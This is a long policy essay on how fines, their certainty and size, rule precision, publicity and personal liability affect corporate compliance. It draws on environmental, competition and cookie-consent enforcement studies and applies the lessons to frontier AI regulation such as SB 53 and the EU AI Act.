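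Earnhart and Friesen also mention explanations that have nothing to do with goodwill. A manager who sees a neighbouring plant receive a fine may conclude that the "storm has passed", perhaps because the regulator has used up its budget for the year. The data cover sanctions and discharges but not what managers thought, so they can't show which explanation is right. Regulators might also have responded to worsening pollution with a burst of small sanctions, which would produce a similar pattern even if the sanctions didn't make pollution worse. Earnhart and Friesen tried to exclude this by using only the previous year's sanctions and comparing each plant with itself over time. Their statistical test found no sign of this problem for sanctions against the plant itself. For sanctions against other plants, they rely on the argument that one plant's discharges shouldn't affect how regulators treat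 another.

A fine can crowd out goodwill only if the developer has some to begin with. At least some frontier developers presumably did, since they published safety frameworks before any law required them to. If fines do crowd out goodwill, the risk to compliance is greatest under a law like SB 53, where the fine is too small to make up for whatever goodwill it drives out.

### What environmental managers said they would do

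A survey by the same researchers, *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Earnhart and Friesen, 2012), gives some idea of how large w can be. They contacted 1,003 chemical plants and got usable answers from about 27%. The respondents were the people who sign the plants' discharge reports, so they knew the subject far better than the students who take part in most deterrence experiments.

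Interviewers described a plant that could spend $10,000 a year on better maintenance to cut its chance of breaking its permit and paying a $10,000 fine from 10% to 1%. The maintenance would save only $900 in expected fines, so a company that cared only about the fine would refuse it. Yet 87% of respondents said their plant would pay for the maintenance. Some may have wanted to sound responsible, but chemical plants tend to stay far below their limits in practice, so the answers aren't obviously insincere. Respondents who said their plant's managers and staff cared more about the environment were also more likely to say it would choose maintenance.

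The interviewers then told everyone that their plant had been unlucky and had to pay the $10,000 fine. When offered the same choice again on the same terms, 92% chose maintenance. In one further version, the interviewers raised the fine to between $20,000 and $200,000. In another, they raised the chance that a plant without maintenance would be fined to between 20% and 99%. In each, 97% chose maintenance.

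Earnhart and Friesen's survey found no difference between how plants respond to the likelihood of a fine and how they respond to its size. They conclude that plants respond equally to both, but the survey could have missed a sizeable difference. So many respondents had already chosen maintenance that only 16 changed their answer when the fine rose, and 17 when its likelihood rose. In each case, 14 of them switched towards maintenance.

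The answers also fit the expected-penalty model poorly. Even a 99% chance of a $10,000 fine doesn't justify $10,000 of maintenance, because the maintenance still leaves a 1% chance of paying the fine. Of the larger fines, only the $200,000 one justifies the maintenance. The managers who switched seem to have taken the problem more seriously because the threat was greater, whether or not the expected savings covered the cost. That is close to the opposite of crowding out, although a threat in a telephone interview is unlikely to cause much resentment.

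Under the standard model, the imaginary fine shouldn't have changed anyone's answer, because it left the chance and size of future fines unchanged. But of the 27 respondents who changed their answer after imagining the fine, 20 switched towards maintenance. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Can Punishment Generate Specific Deterrence without Updating?*, suggest that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and a recent fine is easy to recall. They cite a study of video rentals in which customers who had paid a late fee returned later rentals more promptly, even though the fee hadn't changed. None of the surveyed plants had received a real fine in the previous two years.

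### One fine and everyone who hears about it

Paper mills seem to have responded far more to the news of a fine than to its size. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, used monthly reports from 217 large US pulp, paper and paperboard mills. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills broke their discharge limits 423 times, and regulators inspected them 2,132 times but imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

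An additional fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, and the effect fell to about 27% in the second year. The mill that paid the fine improved only slightly more than mills that had seen a neighbour pay. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to reputation, because every mill in the state can see from a fine that the regulator is willing to impose one.

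The size of the fine mattered much less. Increasing a fine by 1% reduced violations by 0.11%, so doubling it would reduce them by around 7%. An extra inspection had some effect on the inspected mill, but less than a fine did. Formal warnings and orders without a financial penalty had no detectable effect.

Fines outperformed inspections, but a new fine is probably better understood as raising certainty than severity. Certainty depends on whether an authority acts on violations as well as whether it detects them. The mills reported their own violations, so regulators usually knew about them already, and another inspection would rarely have improved detection. But with only one fine for every 18 violations, the mills had good reason to doubt that the regulator would act. A new fine removed some of that doubt.

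The two-thirds figure may be too high, because regulators are more likely to impose a fine after an unusually bad period, and violations tend to fall after such a period even without a fine. Shimshack and Ward controlled for differences between mills, trends over time and each mill's earlier emissions, but they had only 24 fines to study.

Their result also seems to conflict with Earnhart and Friesen's chemical plant study, in which weak enforcement made pollution worse. This may be partly because the two studies counted different sanctions. State agencies imposed 22 of the 24 fines against paper mills, but Earnhart and Friesen counted only federal sanctions, because most state actions carried no financial penalty and the rest were much smaller. If chemical plants were also watching the state agencies, the study classed some months with strong enforcement as having none. Fine size may also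 explain part of the difference. Earnhart and Friesen estimate that more frequent sanctions begin to reduce pollution once the sanctions reach $12,000, and the average fine against a paper mill was about four times that.

Both studies depend on companies reporting their own violations honestly. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations in months when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. This check is weak because inspectors had to discuss their plans with the mill's management beforehand, which gave a dishonest mill time to clean up. The better safeguard is that an employee can go to prison for falsifying a report, while the company pays the fine for a violation the employee reports honestly.

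Frontier developers have far fewer cases to learn from than paper mills, whose violations are frequent and mostly small. If reputation works the same way for them, the first fine under a frontier AI law could have a large effect, but so could the first well-known violation that goes unpunished.

### Cartels in the laboratory

Becker predicted that someone indifferent to risk responds only to the expected fine, which is the probability of a fine multiplied by its size. Researchers can test this in an experiment, where they set both. In *Antitrust and the “Beckerian Proposition”*, Chowdhury and Wandschneider (2018) held the expected fine constant in a laboratory market, varied the probability and size of the fine, and recorded cartel activity, prices and stability.

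Maria Bigoni and colleagues added leniency to the comparison in *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015). Their participants acted as competing firms, which could discuss prices before setting them but risked a fine if they did. Without leniency, cartel formation depended mainly on the probability of detection and the expected fine, but with leniency the size of the fine mattered most. High fines then deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of discovering them itself.

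Distrust explains this effect. A higher fine increases what a firm loses if its partner reports first, so a firm that doesn't trust its partner stays out of the cartel. Without leniency, a low fine could even help a cartel, because participants reported the cartel, at some cost to themselves, to punish a partner who had undercut the agreed price.

The employees who might report a frontier developer don't pay its fines, so a higher fine gives them no reason to report it before a colleague does. The finding that high fines can work without inspections therefore doesn't apply to frontier developers unless the law gives employees their own reason to report.

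Results also depend on who takes part in an experiment. Earnhart and Friesen note that students in experiments about regulation usually respond more to the size of a penalty than to its likelihood. Prisoners in one of those experiments responded more to the likelihood, and environmental managers in the survey responded to both about equally. Experiments with students playing for small sums can show how leniency changes the incentives in a cartel, since those depend on the rules of the game. But they are poor evidence of whether a company with lawyers and a launch date would respond more to a 10% higher fine or to a 10% higher chance of paying one.

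### The Campbell review

The broadest survey of the evidence is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration research network, which produces such reviews for policymakers. The researchers searched for every study in English that measured how laws, sanctions or regulators' actions affected corporate offending. They judged 265 studies eligible, but many did not report enough data to calculate an effect. According to the published abstract, the review summarised 106 studies.

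The researchers sorted the studies by type of intervention, by subject (individuals, companies or whole areas) and by whether the study followed its subjects over time. They had enough data to calculate 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four of those were statistically significant.

| Intervention | Average effect on companies |
|---|---|
| New or stricter laws | Very small reduction in offending, on the edge of statistical significance |
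| Punitive sanctions, such as fines and prosecutions | No significant effect |
| Regulatory policies, such as inspections and agency budgets | Contradictory |
| Several interventions together | Small but significant reduction |

The results for regulatory policies conflict sharply between study designs. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found, on average, a strong and significant reduction in offending. Eighteen that correlated regulation with offending found that offending was slightly higher where there was more regulation. The review's conclusion that no company-level effect was significant overlooks the eight studies.

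Such correlations can mislead because regulators inspect companies they already suspect, so more inspections go with more violations even if every inspection does some good. Simpson and colleagues found that studies with control variables tended to report weaker deterrence than studies without them, and that experiments reported weaker deterrence than non-experimental studies. This is the opposite of what we would expect if better designs removed the bias. Older studies also found stronger effects than newer ones, perhaps because their methods were weaker. These comparisons often included very few studies, but the pattern is a reason to discount the stronger early results.

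The review can't show whether certainty or severity matters more, because its "punitive sanctions" category includes both the size of fines and the likelihood of prosecution, so a weak effect of one could mask a strong effect of the other. The finding that combined interventions work is more useful, and it agrees with the interaction that Earnhart and Friesen found at chemical plants. But it is based on only six studies of companies, and the average correlation is about 0.11, which would account for roughly 1% of the variation in offending.

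Van Rooij and Fine, in *How to Punish a Corporation*, offer a reason why so many of these studies found no deterrent effect. Research on street crime suggests that punishment may begin to deter only once its certainty passes some threshold, and corporate punishment may be too rare to reach it. If so, doubling a 1% chance of a sanction would achieve little, but raising it to 30% might still deter. Van Rooij and Fine recommend that authorities concentrate on certainty, including by collecting the fines they impose.

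The threshold is plausible but hard to test, because it can be used to explain away any study in which more inspections failed to improve compliance. Earnhart and Friesen's estimates show a similar threshold, but in severity, since more frequent sanctions reduced pollution only when the sanction exceeded about $12,000.

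## What clearer duties achieve, and how precise rules fail

The chemical plants and paper mills in the water pollution studies had permits with numerical limits. It was clear when a plant had exceeded its limit, so researchers could compare the effects of a sanction's likelihood and size without having to interpret the duty. Few duties on frontier developers are that clear. Lawmakers can make them more precise, but precision has worked much better for some duties than for others.

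### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas people subject to a standard have to predict what a court or regulator will decide.

The better choice therefore depends partly on how often a situation arises. A rule takes a lot of work to write, because lawmakers have to study the subject first, but it is easy to learn and apply. If a million drivers take the same bend every year, it makes sense to work out the safe speed once and put up a sign. If a situation is rare, or different every time, most of the effort of writing a rule is wasted.

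By this reasoning, frontier AI seems poorly suited to detailed rules, because only a handful of companies build it and their models change within months. But some duties, such as reporting incidents by a set deadline, can stay the same for years even as the models change.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how precise it is. "Test every new model for help with biological weapons" is decided in advance but has very little detail, while a court that later applies "reasonable care" may draw fine distinctions between models. Precision is also separate from coverage. California's definition of a critical safety incident is fairly precise about stolen model weights, but it leaves out thefts that injure nobody.

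Duties also differ in whether they prescribe an action, an outcome or a management process, and each type has its own weakness.

| What the duty prescribes | Pollution example | Frontier AI example | How a company can comply without reducing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | Install a filter | Report an incident within 72 hours | Do exactly what the duty lists and nothing else |
| An outcome | Keep discharges below a limit | Mitigate systemic risk | Perform well only where someone measures |
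| A management process | Write a plan to reduce toxic waste | Publish and follow a safety framework | Write a plan that promises little |

### Too much care or too little

In the yes-or-no model used so far, a vague duty always weakens the incentive to comply. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed companies that can choose how much care to take, and found that a vague duty can either weaken or strengthen their incentive to comply. An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), sets out their model.

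One of its examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway saves money by taking less care, but pays for the damage if a court later decides that it exceeded the acceptable risk. If the railway can't predict the court's decision, it has two conflicting incentives. It may escape liability even if it is careless, which is a reason to take less care. But extra care makes it less likely to be found liable, and a railway that isn't liable pays for none of the damage, including damage from fires that a careful railway would have caused anyway.

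Let x be the amount of risk the railway creates, L(x) the expected damage, and q(x) the probability that the court holds it liable. At the level of risk that is best for society, x*, the railway has an incentive to take too much care if

q′(x*)L(x*) > [1 − q(x*)]L′(x*)

and too little if the inequality is reversed. The left side is what the railway gains because a little more care makes liability less likely. The right side is the extra damage that it ignores because it may never have to pay.

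The two sides need not balance even if the court is as likely to be too strict as too lenient, because the balance also depends on the size of the penalty for falling just short of the standard. If a railway that does so pays only for the additional damage this caused, the left side disappears and the railway takes too little care.

A fixed fine can produce both results. Suppose an adequate test of a new model takes eight weeks, each week costs $10 million, and a developer whose test is too short expects to pay $100 million. In the table, the developer knows only a range for the required length and considers every length in it equally likely. (The figures are invented.)

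| What the developer knows about the required length | Cheapest choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly eight weeks | Test for eight weeks | $80 million |
| Between seven and nine weeks | Test for nine weeks | $90 million |
| Between four and twelve weeks | Do not test | $100 million |

With a narrow range, the developer tests for an extra week to be safe. With a wide range, it would need twelve weeks to be safe, at a cost of $120 million, so paying the fine is cheaper. An eight-week test would cost $80 million and still leave an even chance of the fine, for an expected total of $130 million.

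A slightly vague standard can therefore produce more care than a clear rule, but a very vague one can produce none. A requirement of "adequate mitigation" for a new model is probably closer to the very vague kind, because experts disagree about how dangerous these models are.

Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that large companies lobby regulators to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules to get that clarity. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary of the paper (2017), uncertainty hurts companies when authorities are more likely to pursue larger deviations from the law than smaller ones. A developer may therefore ask for clearer duties without trying to weaken them.

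### The French campaign for a "reject" button

Cookies are small files that websites store on a visitor's device, often to track the visitor for advertising. EU law requires consent for this. For years, many websites showed a large "accept" button and hid the option to refuse in a menu, and it was unclear whether that was legal.

In October 2020, France's data protection authority, CNIL, published guidelines and a recommendation under which websites had to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them. Websites had until the end of March 2021 to adapt. CNIL then carried out 125 online checks and sent 94 orders to comply, according to its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023). CNIL's *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them* (2021) covers one round of about forty orders. Shortly after the deadline for that round, 30 organisations had complied, and those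 that hadn't replied faced fines of up to 2% of turnover. CNIL fined the largest companies without sending an order first. At the end of 2021, it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their sites made refusing cookies harder than accepting them.

CNIL tracked the 1,000 most popular websites in France between January 2021 and August 2022. The share that placed more than six third-party cookies before the visitor made a choice fell from 24% to 12%, and the share that placed none rose from 20% to 29%. But CNIL began measuring three months after it published its guidance and continued through the orders and fines, with no comparison group of websites elsewhere. The data therefore can't show whether websites changed because they understood the rule or because they feared a fine.

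Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the two in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, using archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites where they found a banner throughout, the share that offered both "accept" and "reject" rose from 3% in 2018 to 31% in 2024. Their software missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

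Across countries, the presence of reject buttons correlated more strongly with published guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). In France, however, the timing suggests that enforcement mattered more. Compliance rose sharply in the months after the fines against Google and Facebook, and again after Google announced that it would redesign its banner, but it did not jump after CNIL's recommendation or when the grace period ended. Toubiana works at CNIL, so the team had no obvious reason to play down CNIL's guidance.

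The timing in France is better evidence than the comparison between countries, because countries that care more about privacy may produce both guidance and compliant websites, even if the guidance has no effect. Austria and Belgium are also counted as having guidance, though they published it only in 2023, near the end of the study. Still, fines can't have been essential everywhere. Denmark had the highest share of sites with a reject button in 2024, at 61%, and the study records no cookie fines there. Slovakia reached 43% with neither guidance nor recorded cases, perhaps because its websites copied changes made elsewhere.

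In the formula, guidance widens the gap between v and k, while a well-publicised fine raises the p that other companies expect. Guidance would have added little incentive while websites thought p was close to zero, and a fine would have had less effect if they hadn't known what to change. The fine against Google also clarified the law, because it showed that CNIL considered a missing reject button unlawful. To separate the two effects completely, an authority would have to choose at random where to publish guidance and where to fine companies.

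France's regulator, CNIL, also had an advantage over regulators that enforce the GDPR. Newman (2026), in *EU privacy rules spur platforms’ behavior changes on cookies, CNIL official says*, explains that cookie rules come under a separate directive, which any national authority can enforce itself. CNIL therefore did not have to wait for Ireland's regulator to act. It still had to fine Google again in 2025, this time €325 million over its handling of cookies, so even a clear duty and a record of large fines did not end the company's violations.

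### Letters that name the violation

In May 2021, the campaign group noyb sent draft complaints to the companies behind 516 websites. Each draft identified the violations on the site's cookie banner and warned that noyb would file a formal complaint if the company didn't fix them. noyb (2021) reports that companies fixed 42% of the violations within 30 days, but 82% of the companies still had at least one left. Some companies said they wanted a clear ruling before complying, and others worried that their competitors wouldn't comply.

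Companies responded differently to different parts of the same letter. Of those with pre-ticked consent boxes, 68% removed them, while 42% of those without a reject option added one. This fits the idea that clarity helps, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against pre-ticked boxes in 2019 but had made no such ruling on reject buttons. But only 18% added an easy way to withdraw consent, even though the GDPR states that withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Removing a tick probably costs a website less advertising revenue than adding a reject button, so the differences may also reflect cost.

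A later scan showed improvement even at websites that had received no draft complaint. noyb's *Where did all the “reject” buttons come from?!* (2022) compares 1,631 sites in March 2021 and October 2022. Nearly half of all violations had disappeared at the 483 sites that received a draft complaint, and 543 of the other 1,148 sites had also improved their banners. noyb credits deterrence, but French enforcement took place in the same period, and noyb had sent its draft complaints to the most visited sites. No authority had yet decided any of the complaints noyb filed in August 2021.

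The British regulator's campaign had the clearest result (ICO, 2025). The regulator began by assessing the 200 most popular websites in the UK and writing to 134 of them. It then extended the checks to the top 1,000, testing whether each site waited for the visitor's choice before placing advertising cookies, made refusing as easy as accepting, and respected a refusal. It reported that 979 sites had passed by December, 415 without any intervention and 564 after it contacted them. It had issued only 17 preliminary enforcement notices, and 21 sites were still failing.

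About 96% of the sites that had failed corrected the problem, and the ICO reports no fines. The ICO could test every site from outside, tell the company exactly what was wrong, and test again. It also persuaded suppliers of consent software to make their default banners compliant, which made the correction cheaper. The figures are the ICO's own and describe each site on the day of its latest test. They still suggest that large penalties aren't necessary when a duty is clear and cheap to meet, and outsiders can check compliance. Publishing a transparency report on a developer's website is a similar duty, but running a promised internal safety test isn't, because outsiders can't see whether the developer ran it.

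### What websites did within the rules

*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined how websites encourage people to accept cookies while staying within the rules. The researchers visited 2,579 websites in December 2024 and used a computer vision model to estimate how much attention each banner button attracts. Of the banners that fully complied with the law and official recommendations, 38% made "accept" noticeably more prominent than the other buttons, for example by its colour, size or position.

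Websites mostly abandoned designs that a court or authority had ruled unlawful and kept or invented others. Earlier studies found pre-ticked boxes on about half of banners in 2019, but by 2022 the share had fallen to about 2%. Meanwhile, "pay or accept" banners, which charge visitors for access if they refuse tracking, spread from 0.7% of sites in an early study to 6.3% of the European sites that Grossman and colleagues visited. European websites had more reason to make the reject button dull once they could no longer hide it, and they were about 48% more likely than others to make "accept" stand out.

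Visitors can't see whether a website stops using their data after they withdraw consent, though they can see when a button is missing. *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either* (2024) found that 69 of 120 popular websites continued to process data from advertising and analytics cookies after the user had withdrawn consent. In a separate test, 101 of 136 sites told other companies when a user accepted but not when the user withdrew. Checking the websites' traffic would help much more here than a more detailed rule.

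Some sites also limited their compliance to visitors from certain places. Grossman and colleagues found that 115 of about 1,000 European websites showed a banner to visitors from the EU but not to visitors from the United States, although the researchers consider the GDPR to apply to both.

### Open standards and privacy officers

If precise rules encourage companies to do only what the rules list, open standards might make them think further ahead. In *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reported some evidence of this from the United States, which had no general privacy statute. The FTC instead enforced a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders.

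These officers described specific statutes as compliance tasks that they could delegate and finish. The FTC's standard worried them more, because they couldn't be sure which practice the agency would object to next. That uncertainty helped them persuade senior managers to give them staff and involve them early in product design. State laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches also helped, since a breach would embarrass the company publicly.

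Bamberger and Mulligan later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK, and told TeachPrivacy that they had also interviewed engineers and regulators. *Privacy on the Ground* concludes that companies in the more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, tended to rely on compliance processes rather than build privacy into their work. France is therefore good evidence that a clear rule can get companies to add a reject button to their websites, and some evidence that rules don't make companies care about privacy.

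The interviews are weak evidence that ambiguity reduces harm. Privacy officers have good reason to describe their departments as important, and leaders in a field are by definition unusual. Facebook operated under the same standard and the same regulator, and still paid $5 billion. The result does fit Craswell and Calfee's model, in which moderate uncertainty produces extra care as long as companies expect someone to enforce the standard. Without an active regulator, a privacy officer or the head of a safety team could do much less to make managers worry about breaching an ambiguous standard.

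### Duties to make a plan

A safety framework is a form of management-based regulation. The law requires a company to study its own risks and write down how it will reduce them, but does not specify what the company must install or set a limit on harm. This approach suits activities that companies understand better than regulators do.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied American state laws that required manufacturing plants to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. A plant had to review its use of chemicals and set goals, but in many states it didn't have to carry out the plan. Plants in the 14 states with such laws reduced their reported releases of toxic chemicals by roughly 30% more than plants elsewhere, but the difference faded after about six years. One plausible explanation is that plants found cheap fixes when they made their first plan,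 such as repairing a leaking valve or eliminating an unnecessary solvent, and had fewer left to find later.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases. It notes, however, that reported releases depend on whether regulators can verify them. Both studies relied on plants' own reports, so a plant under pressure to show progress might have changed its estimates rather than cut its releases.

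A factory that does not have to follow its plan loses nothing by listing every improvement its engineers can think of, but SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking the promises in its framework. Planning also saved factories money by reducing chemical waste, whereas a safety framework may commit a developer to delaying a profitable release.

A plan can cover only the risks that the people writing it foresee. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines the regimes for online platforms, data protection and financial services, and the EU's AI Act. All four rely mainly on companies to identify risks, introduce safeguards, monitor for failures and make improvements. Reed and colleagues argue that this becomes less effective when AI systems choose their own way to reach a goal, because the people responsible can neither predict nor fully control what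 the systems do. A developer could follow its framework exactly and still release a model that causes harm in a way the framework did not cover.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Volkswagen exploited the difference between passing an emissions test and polluting less. Its software detected the laboratory test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

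Volkswagen broke the law, although the case is often described only as a failure of precise rules. American regulations banned "defeat devices", meaning designs that make emission controls less effective in normal driving. Without this broader ban, the company could have argued that its cars had passed the only test the law required. With the ban, regulators could use a precise test, which made cars easy to compare, and still punish a company for cheating on it.

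European car makers had more room to exploit the rules, because EU law allowed them to reduce emission controls where this was necessary to protect the engine. Several used this exception to turn the controls down in ordinary cool weather, until the Court of Justice interpreted it much more narrowly in rulings from 2020 onwards. Between 2000 and 2014, the EU cut its limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars by 84%, from 0.5 to 0.08 grams per kilometre. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that emissions on real roads fell by only about 40%, so the stricter limits had mostly improved laboratory results.

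In 2017 the EU added an emissions test on public roads, using portable instruments. Car makers still had to meet a numerical limit, but they could no longer predict the exact test conditions, and newer diesel models polluted much less in normal use. This suggests that the predictable test was more of a problem than the numerical limit. A law that required AI models to pass a fixed, published set of questions would repeat the mistake, because a developer could train its model on those questions.

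### The Digital Markets Act

EU competition law traditionally relied on a broad standard that prohibits dominant companies from abusing their position. To apply it, the European Commission had to define the market and show that the company dominated it and that its conduct could harm competition. In 2010, the Commission opened a case about Google's preference for its own shopping service. It fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024.

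The Digital Markets Act (DMA) was the EU's attempt to avoid such delays. It applies to large online platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", based mainly on their turnover and number of users. Since March 2024, gatekeepers have had to follow a list of specific duties. For example, they may not rank their own services above competitors' and must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission doesn't have to prove harm to competition in each case.

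This made enforcement faster. The Commission opened its first investigations in March 2024, and 13 months later it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. Apple had restricted how developers could direct customers to offers outside its App Store. Meta had asked users to accept personalised advertising or pay for a subscription, which the Commission did not consider a real choice. Both companies appealed.

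Most of the argument had moved from whether a duty applied to what counted as complying with it. Apple allowed links to outside offers but attached fees and conditions that made them less attractive. The choice Meta gave users was not the one the Commission had in mind. The DMA partly covers such cases by requiring compliance to be effective and banning circumvention. As with Volkswagen, the specific duties needed a broader standard behind them.

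The DMA also lets the Commission specify how a particular gatekeeper must carry out some of its duties. In March 2025, after about six months of proceedings, the Commission set detailed requirements for how Apple must make iPhones work with other companies' devices. In January 2026 it opened similar proceedings on how Google must share search data and open Android to competing AI services. Setting requirements for each company is slower than writing one rule for everyone, but the Commission can wait until it has seen how a company interprets the general duty.

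After the fines, Apple revised its terms for developers in June 2025, and Meta agreed in December 2025 to offer European users a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. Some disputes remain unsettled, and these changes may be further attempts at minimal compliance. There is therefore better evidence for the speed of DMA decisions than for their effect on competition.

### When frontier AI duties should become rules

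In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that frontier AI regulation start mostly with high-level principles, such as a duty to develop and deploy models safely, while regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. They say governments should urgently build expertise in the meantime, and the duties should probably become more specific over time. Because the right level of detail can differ between duties, lawmakers could write some as specific rules from the start.

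Their argument rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.
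- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if some of these are wrong. The move to rules therefore depends on what regulators and developers have learned, and need not happen for all duties at once. A reporting deadline can be a rule now because it requires no agreement about which models are dangerous. Setting a fixed threshold for dangerous help with biological weapons requires much more knowledge, and a mistaken threshold could lead developers to design their safeguards for the wrong test.

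The assumption that regulators are good at judging adequacy is the hardest to accept, because a regulator has to show in a legal dispute that the company's practice was inadequate, which is harder than noticing a weakness. European authorities needed more than four years to settle whether Meta could treat advertising as part of its contract with users. The assumption is still plausible, since a person who couldn't design a bridge may notice that an engineer has failed to account for wind. But if a regulator can't reliably tell adequate from inadequate mitigation, v and k are close together and the principle gives developers little reason to comply.

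Close oversight is therefore an essential part of the proposal. The EU's AI Act comes much nearer to providing it than SB 53 does.

Rules based on experience also carry a risk, because most of the experience will come from developers. If a regulator writes today's common practice into law, it may adopt tests that developers chose because they were cheap or didn't delay a release. Outside evaluators could help by trying other tests before any becomes a legal requirement, but they would need access to the models.

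## Personal liability, publicity and orders to stop

A company that receives a large fine usually faces other consequences at the same time. Newspapers report the violation, managers may lose their jobs, and the authority often orders the company to change its conduct. If compliance then improves, it is easy to credit the size of the fine when something else was the cause. In the American cartel cases, for example, managers faced prison while their companies faced fines.

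### What companies say they fear

British competition law allows fines on companies of up to 10% of annual turnover, prison sentences of up to five years for individuals, and bans of up to 15 years on acting as a company director. In 2007 the consultancy Deloitte, working for the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the UK's competition authority, asked companies and lawyers which sanctions mattered most. Deloitte held 30 interviews and telephoned 202 companies and 234 senior competition lawyers, according to *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017), a literature review by the OFT's successor.

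Companies ranked criminal penalties as the strongest motive to comply, followed by disqualification of directors, bad publicity, fines and damages claims. In *Disqualification Orders for Directors Involved in Cartels*, Stephan notes that the lawyers ranked fines second, and suggests that companies ranked them lower because most large firms can absorb the cost.

When Deloitte's report came out in November 2007, however, no British court had convicted anyone of the cartel offence or disqualified a director for breaching competition law. Companies had ranked two threats that nobody had yet carried out above one that the OFT actually used. The ranking also gives only the order of the threats, so prison may have mattered much more than a fine or only slightly more. And companies that agree to answer a competition authority's questions may be more law-abiding than those that refuse.

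A larger survey, London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), found smaller differences. Its respondents, more than 500 large companies and 300 smaller ones, ranked reputational damage and criminal sanctions first, with fines close behind. A small group of legal advisers again gave fines more weight than companies did.

In a Dutch survey, business people and advisers repeatedly chose between two detailed alternatives instead of giving a ranking, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much each sanction mattered. *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* reports that a personal fine raised the probability of compliance by 13 percentage points, and a large company fine by about half as much. The same review describes Australian data from 2005 that did not support the idea that business people saw prison as much more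 serious than the penalties they already faced.

The evidence from data protection favours fines. noyb surveyed more than 1,000 data protection professionals at European companies in 2024. About two-thirds said that a decision that fined their own company would influence its decision-makers, and about six in ten said the same of fines against other organisations. But noyb asked whether a fine would have an influence, which is easier to agree with than a claim that it would have more influence than another measure. noyb campaigns for stronger enforcement, so people who share that aim were probably more likely to respond. Data protection officers also have more say inside a company when its managers worry about fines. The GDPR leaves prison terms to national law, so few of these officers would have seen a manager face one.

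### Prison and management bans

A fine on a company affects the responsible managers late, if at all. In EU cartel cases that ended between 2008 and 2010, the fine came on average more than five years after the cartel had stopped, and Stephan notes that appeals could add up to six more years. Managers can be fined directly, but the company can quietly reimburse them, which it can't do for a prison sentence.

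The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 1980 that company fines are still the better tool, and that prison is necessary only if an individual couldn't pay the right fine. This works if shareholders can control managers cheaply. If they can't, a high company fine mostly leads to expensive internal monitoring, and punishing managers directly may cost society less.

British prosecutors have had great difficulty winning convictions for the cartel offence, which took effect in 2003. By 2011 they had one successful case, in which three businessmen pleaded guilty in 2008 to rigging bids for marine hoses. The three had first been caught in the United States and had agreed to plead guilty in Britain as part of a US plea bargain. A trial of four British Airways executives collapsed in 2010. In 2015 a jury acquitted two managers accused of fixing the price of steel water tanks, although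 a third had pleaded guilty.

The content of the rule was part of the problem. Prosecutors had to prove that a defendant had acted dishonestly, but in a 2007 survey only about six in ten members of the British public considered price-fixing dishonest. In the same survey, 11% thought prison an appropriate punishment for it, while 48% supported a ban from senior management. Parliament removed the dishonesty requirement in 2013 but also added new exclusions and defences (O'Regan, 2017, *Criminal enforcement of competition law*). Prosecutions remained rare, and the Competition Law Association's *United Kingdom National Report* (2018) still described the powers against individuals as underused.

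A severe punishment that courts hardly ever impose may deter less than a milder one. Suppose an executive will receive a $500,000 bonus if a model launches on time, which means skipping a promised test. The table values prison at $2 million a year, a figure that Robert Lande and Joshua Davis settled on after comparing several estimates, including compensation for wrongful imprisonment. (The other figures are invented.)

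| What the executive risks | Cost to the executive | Chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pay cut after the company is fined | $200,000 | 30% | $60,000 |
| Two years in prison | $4 million | 1% | $40,000 |
| A five-year management ban | $3 million | 20% | $600,000 |

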